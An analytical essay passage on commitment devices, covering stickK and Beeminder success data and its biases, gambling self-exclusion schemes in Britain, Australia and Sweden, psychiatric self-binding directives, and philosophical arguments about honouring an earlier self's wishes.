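*Sticky Goals* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) analysed 75,828 public goals that stickK users had set between 2013 and 2018. About a third had money at stake. An average of 79.9% of reporting periods counted as successful for goals with a stake, compared with 9.8% for goals without one. Promoters of newer services have used stickK's records as advertising. One pitch, in the online forum discussion *Open question*, cites a gap of 60 percentage points as evidence that these contracts are "surprisingly effective".

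The gap could be this large even if stakes had no effect. Suppose that, whether or not they stake money, determined users succeed 80% of the time and curious users succeed 10% of the time. If all the determined users choose stakes and none of the curious ones do, the two groups' success rates will differ by 70 points. Lee and colleagues warn that users who chose stakes may have been more motivated or confident from the start.

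The reporting rule probably widens the gap. Someone with no money at stake who gets bored with the website has little reason to file reports, so she counts as failing every week even if she still goes to the gym. Someone with $20 at stake has a reason to report, but also a reason to lie. In two-thirds of the goals with a stake, users were their own referees, so their penalty for failing was the smaller of the stake and the discomfort of lying. Users with a friend as referee reported about as much success as those without one, which could mean that few people lie or that few friends check.

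Most people who bet on their own weight loss with British bookmakers lost, although they too had money at stake. Their targets were often extreme, and a bookmaker who accepted a false report would lose money. We can learn very little about the effect of the stake from success rates like these, because they depend so much on the goal, the person and the checking. The randomised trials avoided this problem.

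*Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*, by Jangra, Shah and Kumaraguru, covers 397,456 stickK commitments made up to August 2023, with $35.5 million at stake in total. Users lost $4.2 million for periods in which nobody filed a report and $1.5 million for periods reported as failures. Some of the users who filed no report had presumably given up, but others may have kept to their goals and stopped using the site. Users succeeded more often when they staked more money or named stickK or an anti-charity as the recipient, but they chose these terms themselves, so the terms may not have caused the difference.

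Beeminder's data are even harder to interpret. In a reply in the forum thread *Beeminder aggregate analysis*, the company explains that it usually can't tell from its records whether someone reached their goal or gave up. Users who never pay may be highly motivated, or may have set targets so easy that nothing changed. The company suggests that it helps the highest-paying users most, since they would otherwise leave. But partially naive users might also keep paying because they expect each new stake to be enough.

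#### Users' accounts

Users' accounts disagree about whether the money matters. *My experience using financial commitments to overcome akrasia* (Howard, 2024) describes ten months with Forfeit, an app that charges users unless they send a photograph showing they did a task. "Akrasia" means acting against one's own better judgement. Howard found the app "shockingly effective" and could not remember a bigger improvement in his life. In *Beeminding for fun and profit*, byorgey (2013) was also satisfied after six months with Beeminder, having lost only $5.

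jack (2013), in *Beeminder*, liked the graph and the reminder emails but would have preferred to do without the stake. For such a user, most of the benefit may come from keeping records. Beck (2013), in *Beeminding Diabetes*, failed all three of her diabetes goals within three days, partly because of a midnight snack. Blood glucose also depends on things a person can't fully control, so a stake on it may punish bad luck as well as weakness.

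In the forum thread *What to do when you're falling behind?*, a user eight hours from a charge said they would have to enter dummy data to avoid paying. Someone replied advising against this and pointed out that the user could explain any real obstacle to the support staff. These stories come from a few people who chose to write about themselves, but they show how the same service can work as a penalty for one person and a diary for another.

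### Gambling bans

A self-exclusion register lists people who have asked gambling companies to turn them away. Anyone who lives in the United Kingdom can join Gamstop, the national scheme for online gambling, for free in a few minutes. Gamstop checks the person's identity, and gambling companies then check the register whenever someone tries to open or use an online account. The ban can take up to 24 hours to start, according to Gamstop's *Register*. Companies must take part, and the Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusion with GAMSTOP* says the regulator has acted against several that failed to use the system.

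People choose a ban of six months, one year or five years, or five years with automatic renewal, and Gamstop won't lift it early. After this minimum period, the ban continues for another seven years unless the person signs in, gets a code and phones to have it removed, according to Gamstop's *My exclusion has expired How do I remove it*. The ban removes an option during the minimum period, but afterwards it works more like a very small penalty, since one phone call ends it.

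In July 2026, Gamstop (2026) had 614,738 people on its register, more than half of them for five years. Registrations had reached a monthly record of 12,236 in May. During the 2026 World Cup, they typically fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, especially on the next working day. This fits the idea that people bind themselves when temptation has passed, though some may have registered later because they were watching the football.

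Australia's register, BetStop, opened in August 2023 and covers licensed online and telephone betting. By the end of 2025, 54,859 people had registered and 35,135 of them still had active bans, according to ACMA's *BetStop* (2026). The other 19,724 had either completed their bans or cancelled them early, but there is no separate count for each group, so it's unclear how many changed their minds.

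#### Gambling during a ban

Sweden's self-exclusion register, Spelpaus, has run since 2019 and is one of the broadest. It offers bans of one, three, six or twelve months, which apply to all licensed websites, casinos, betting shops and gambling machines. In May 2022, Håkansson and Komzia surveyed 1,505 people who had gambled in the past year (*Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, 2023). Among the 135 who had used Spelpaus, 49% of those who answered the question said they had gambled while banned. The figure was 38% in a similar survey in 2020, but that survey covered only people who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year, so the rise may not be real.

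The 49% may well overstate how often bans fail. The survey left out anyone who hadn't gambled for a year, which excludes the people for whom Spelpaus worked best. Some of the gambling was also legal, because Spelpaus doesn't cover small casinos in restaurants or lottery tickets from shops. Among people who said how they had gambled, 82% named online casinos, but 43% named lotteries and 24% named restaurant casinos.

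Online casinos are a more serious problem, because foreign sites without a Swedish licence don't check the register. In *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*, a study of patients at a Swedish clinic, unregistered sites were the most common way around the ban. Patients who gambled despite the ban were also more likely to have other psychiatric disorders, so it may be least effective for some of the people who need it most. Users interviewed for *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* valued the respite from gambling but wanted the option to ban themselves from unlicensed sites too.

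Blocking every foreign gambling site would be technically difficult and would amount to state censorship of the internet. Most British banks instead let customers block card payments to gambling businesses. After a customer switches off the block, most banks wait 48 or 72 hours before allowing these payments again, according to Gamstop. The block relies on a code that identifies the type of business, so a payment can get through if a gambling company uses the wrong code.

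A person who breaks a ban once may still gamble much less than before, so the breach rate doesn't measure the ban's effect. Comparing people's gambling before and after they register is not much better, because people often seek help when things are at their worst, and many would have cut back anyway. Researchers would need a comparison group of people who were just as desperate to stop but had no ban.

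A gambling ban is a commitment device only if the gambler asked for it, though a ban requested by someone else may create an identical barrier. *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System*, a Swiss study, points out that some schemes also let operators or relatives have a person excluded.

### Consenting in advance to treatment

In *On Anger*, Seneca mentions people who know they lose self-control when ill and order others not to obey them then. A psychiatric self-binding directive, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, is a legal version of such an order. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder may know her manic episodes begin with sleepless nights and reckless spending. While she is well, she can consent to admission and treatment the next time those signs appear, even if she refuses then. This goes further than an ordinary advance directive, which may only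 record which treatments a patient prefers or rejects.

The Netherlands recognises these directives under its Compulsory Mental Health Care Act, in force since 2020. Patients draw up a directive with the clinician responsible for their care, and must be able to judge their own interests at the time. The directive sets out the circumstances in which they want compulsory care, what that care may include and how long it may last. Even with a directive, a judge must still authorise compulsory care.

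The medical directive removes the patient's option of refusing treatment, but someone else has to decide when it applies. If doctors wait until she is obviously ill, she may already have spent her savings. If they step in after her first sleepless night, they may force treatment on someone who is well and has changed her mind. Enforcing a directive by mistake deprives the patient of her liberty, whereas a stickK referee who wrongly enforces a contract costs the client some money.

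Patients seem to like the idea of self-binding directives. In a British survey that Tania Gergel and colleagues published in 2021, 565 people with bipolar disorder wrote about self-binding, and 82% were in favour. Most supporters explained that illness distorts their thinking. But British law offered no such directive, so they were judging a proposal, and people who write comments may have unusually strong views.

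Much less is known about what the directives achieve. In 2016 Mark de Jong and colleagues pooled four randomised trials of advance statements, in which patients plan for a future crisis, and found 23% fewer compulsory admissions. Such statements need not include consent to forced treatment, so the result may not apply to self-binding directives. The number of compulsory admissions is also a poor measure of a self-binding directive, because one that works as intended leads to a compulsory admission, ideally early and short. Trials would have to measure what patients want to avoid, such as debts, long hospital stays and damaged relationships.

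### Which self should others obey?

Schelling wrote in the 1980s about people who ask others to hold them to a plan. One of his examples is a woman who asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthesia during childbirth, even if she begs for it. If she does beg, the doctor has two clear but conflicting instructions from the same patient. Schelling doubted that the doctor should always follow the earlier one. The law usually protects people's freedom to change their minds, which makes it hard for them to give up that freedom even when they want to.

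In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of following the earlier self's wishes in dementia. He argued that respecting people means letting them shape their lives according to their own values, so someone who can no longer weigh those values should be treated as she decided when she still could. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that the earlier person may have had little idea what her later life would be like. A patient who now seems content has interests of her own, and an old document may be a poor guide to them.

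Dresser raises two objections in reply. The first is that the later self may know more than the earlier one, as in Bryan and colleagues' example of a runner who has forgotten how much running hurts. Evidence could in principle settle this, and a patient who has been through five manic episodes knows far more about the sixth than someone planning for a first. The second objection, which no amount of experience can answer, is that the later self matters just as much even if it has learned nothing.

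Economists have tried to avoid choosing between the selves. Bryan and colleagues describe an approach, associated with Gul and Pesendorfer, in which both choices are correct in their circumstances. Since the choice to commit comes first, the commitment must make the person better off. This works for a diner whose values stay the same from morning to noon, but it assumes that the planning self was not wrong. Under another approach, a device is acceptable only if every self prefers it. This would rule out most gambling bans, because someone trying to log in to a casino would rather not be banned. A third approach treats one of the choices as a mistake, but identifying which one requires evidence beyond the choices themselves. Bryan and colleagues are sympathetic to using psychological data for this.

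#### Elster's doubts

The philosopher Jon Elster helped make Ulysses the standard image of self-binding with his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. By the time he wrote *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he had become more sceptical, especially about politics. He had earlier treated constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself, but came to think that the people who write them mostly want to bind others, such as their opponents and later generations. He also noted that people tend to write constitutions in times of upheaval, when passions run high, so they may not be calm when they make the rules.

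Both doubts can apply to individuals. Someone who bans herself from gambling for five years may do so an hour after a terrible loss, when she is hardly calm. And if Strotz was right that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", binding one's later self is similar to binding the next generation.

One reply is that the planning self, unlike a past generation, often returns. When a manic episode ends, the patient has to live with the debts from it, and she can say whether she is glad that others ignored her refusal. This is close to Bratman's test of whether someone will be glad to have kept a resolution. The test is less reliable here because the treatment may have changed what she thinks, and patients who resent it may be reluctant to tell their doctors. It also can't be used for dementia, since the patient never recovers.

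Another reply is to base authority on the person's condition instead of on which decision came first. The Dutch directive takes effect when the patient can no longer judge her own interests, so she can still change her mind while she is well. But this can't justify holding Ulysses to a bet or a gambler to a ban if they still understand what they are doing. The woman in labour in Schelling's example may be in great pain and still be competent to decide.

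A delay can help in those cases. Beeminder imposes a one-week wait on quitting, so users can quit only if they still want to when the temptation is some way off, much as Strotz advised. Waiting works less well when a craving lasts for months, and it doesn't help a woman in labour, who will give birth before the wait is over.

The earlier self should also have less power when its mistakes would do more harm. Gamstop can reasonably refuse to release a recovered gambler three years into a five-year ban, because she loses only the chance to gamble online. Forcing drugs on a patient who has sensibly changed her mind does far more harm, which is a good reason to require a judge's approval.
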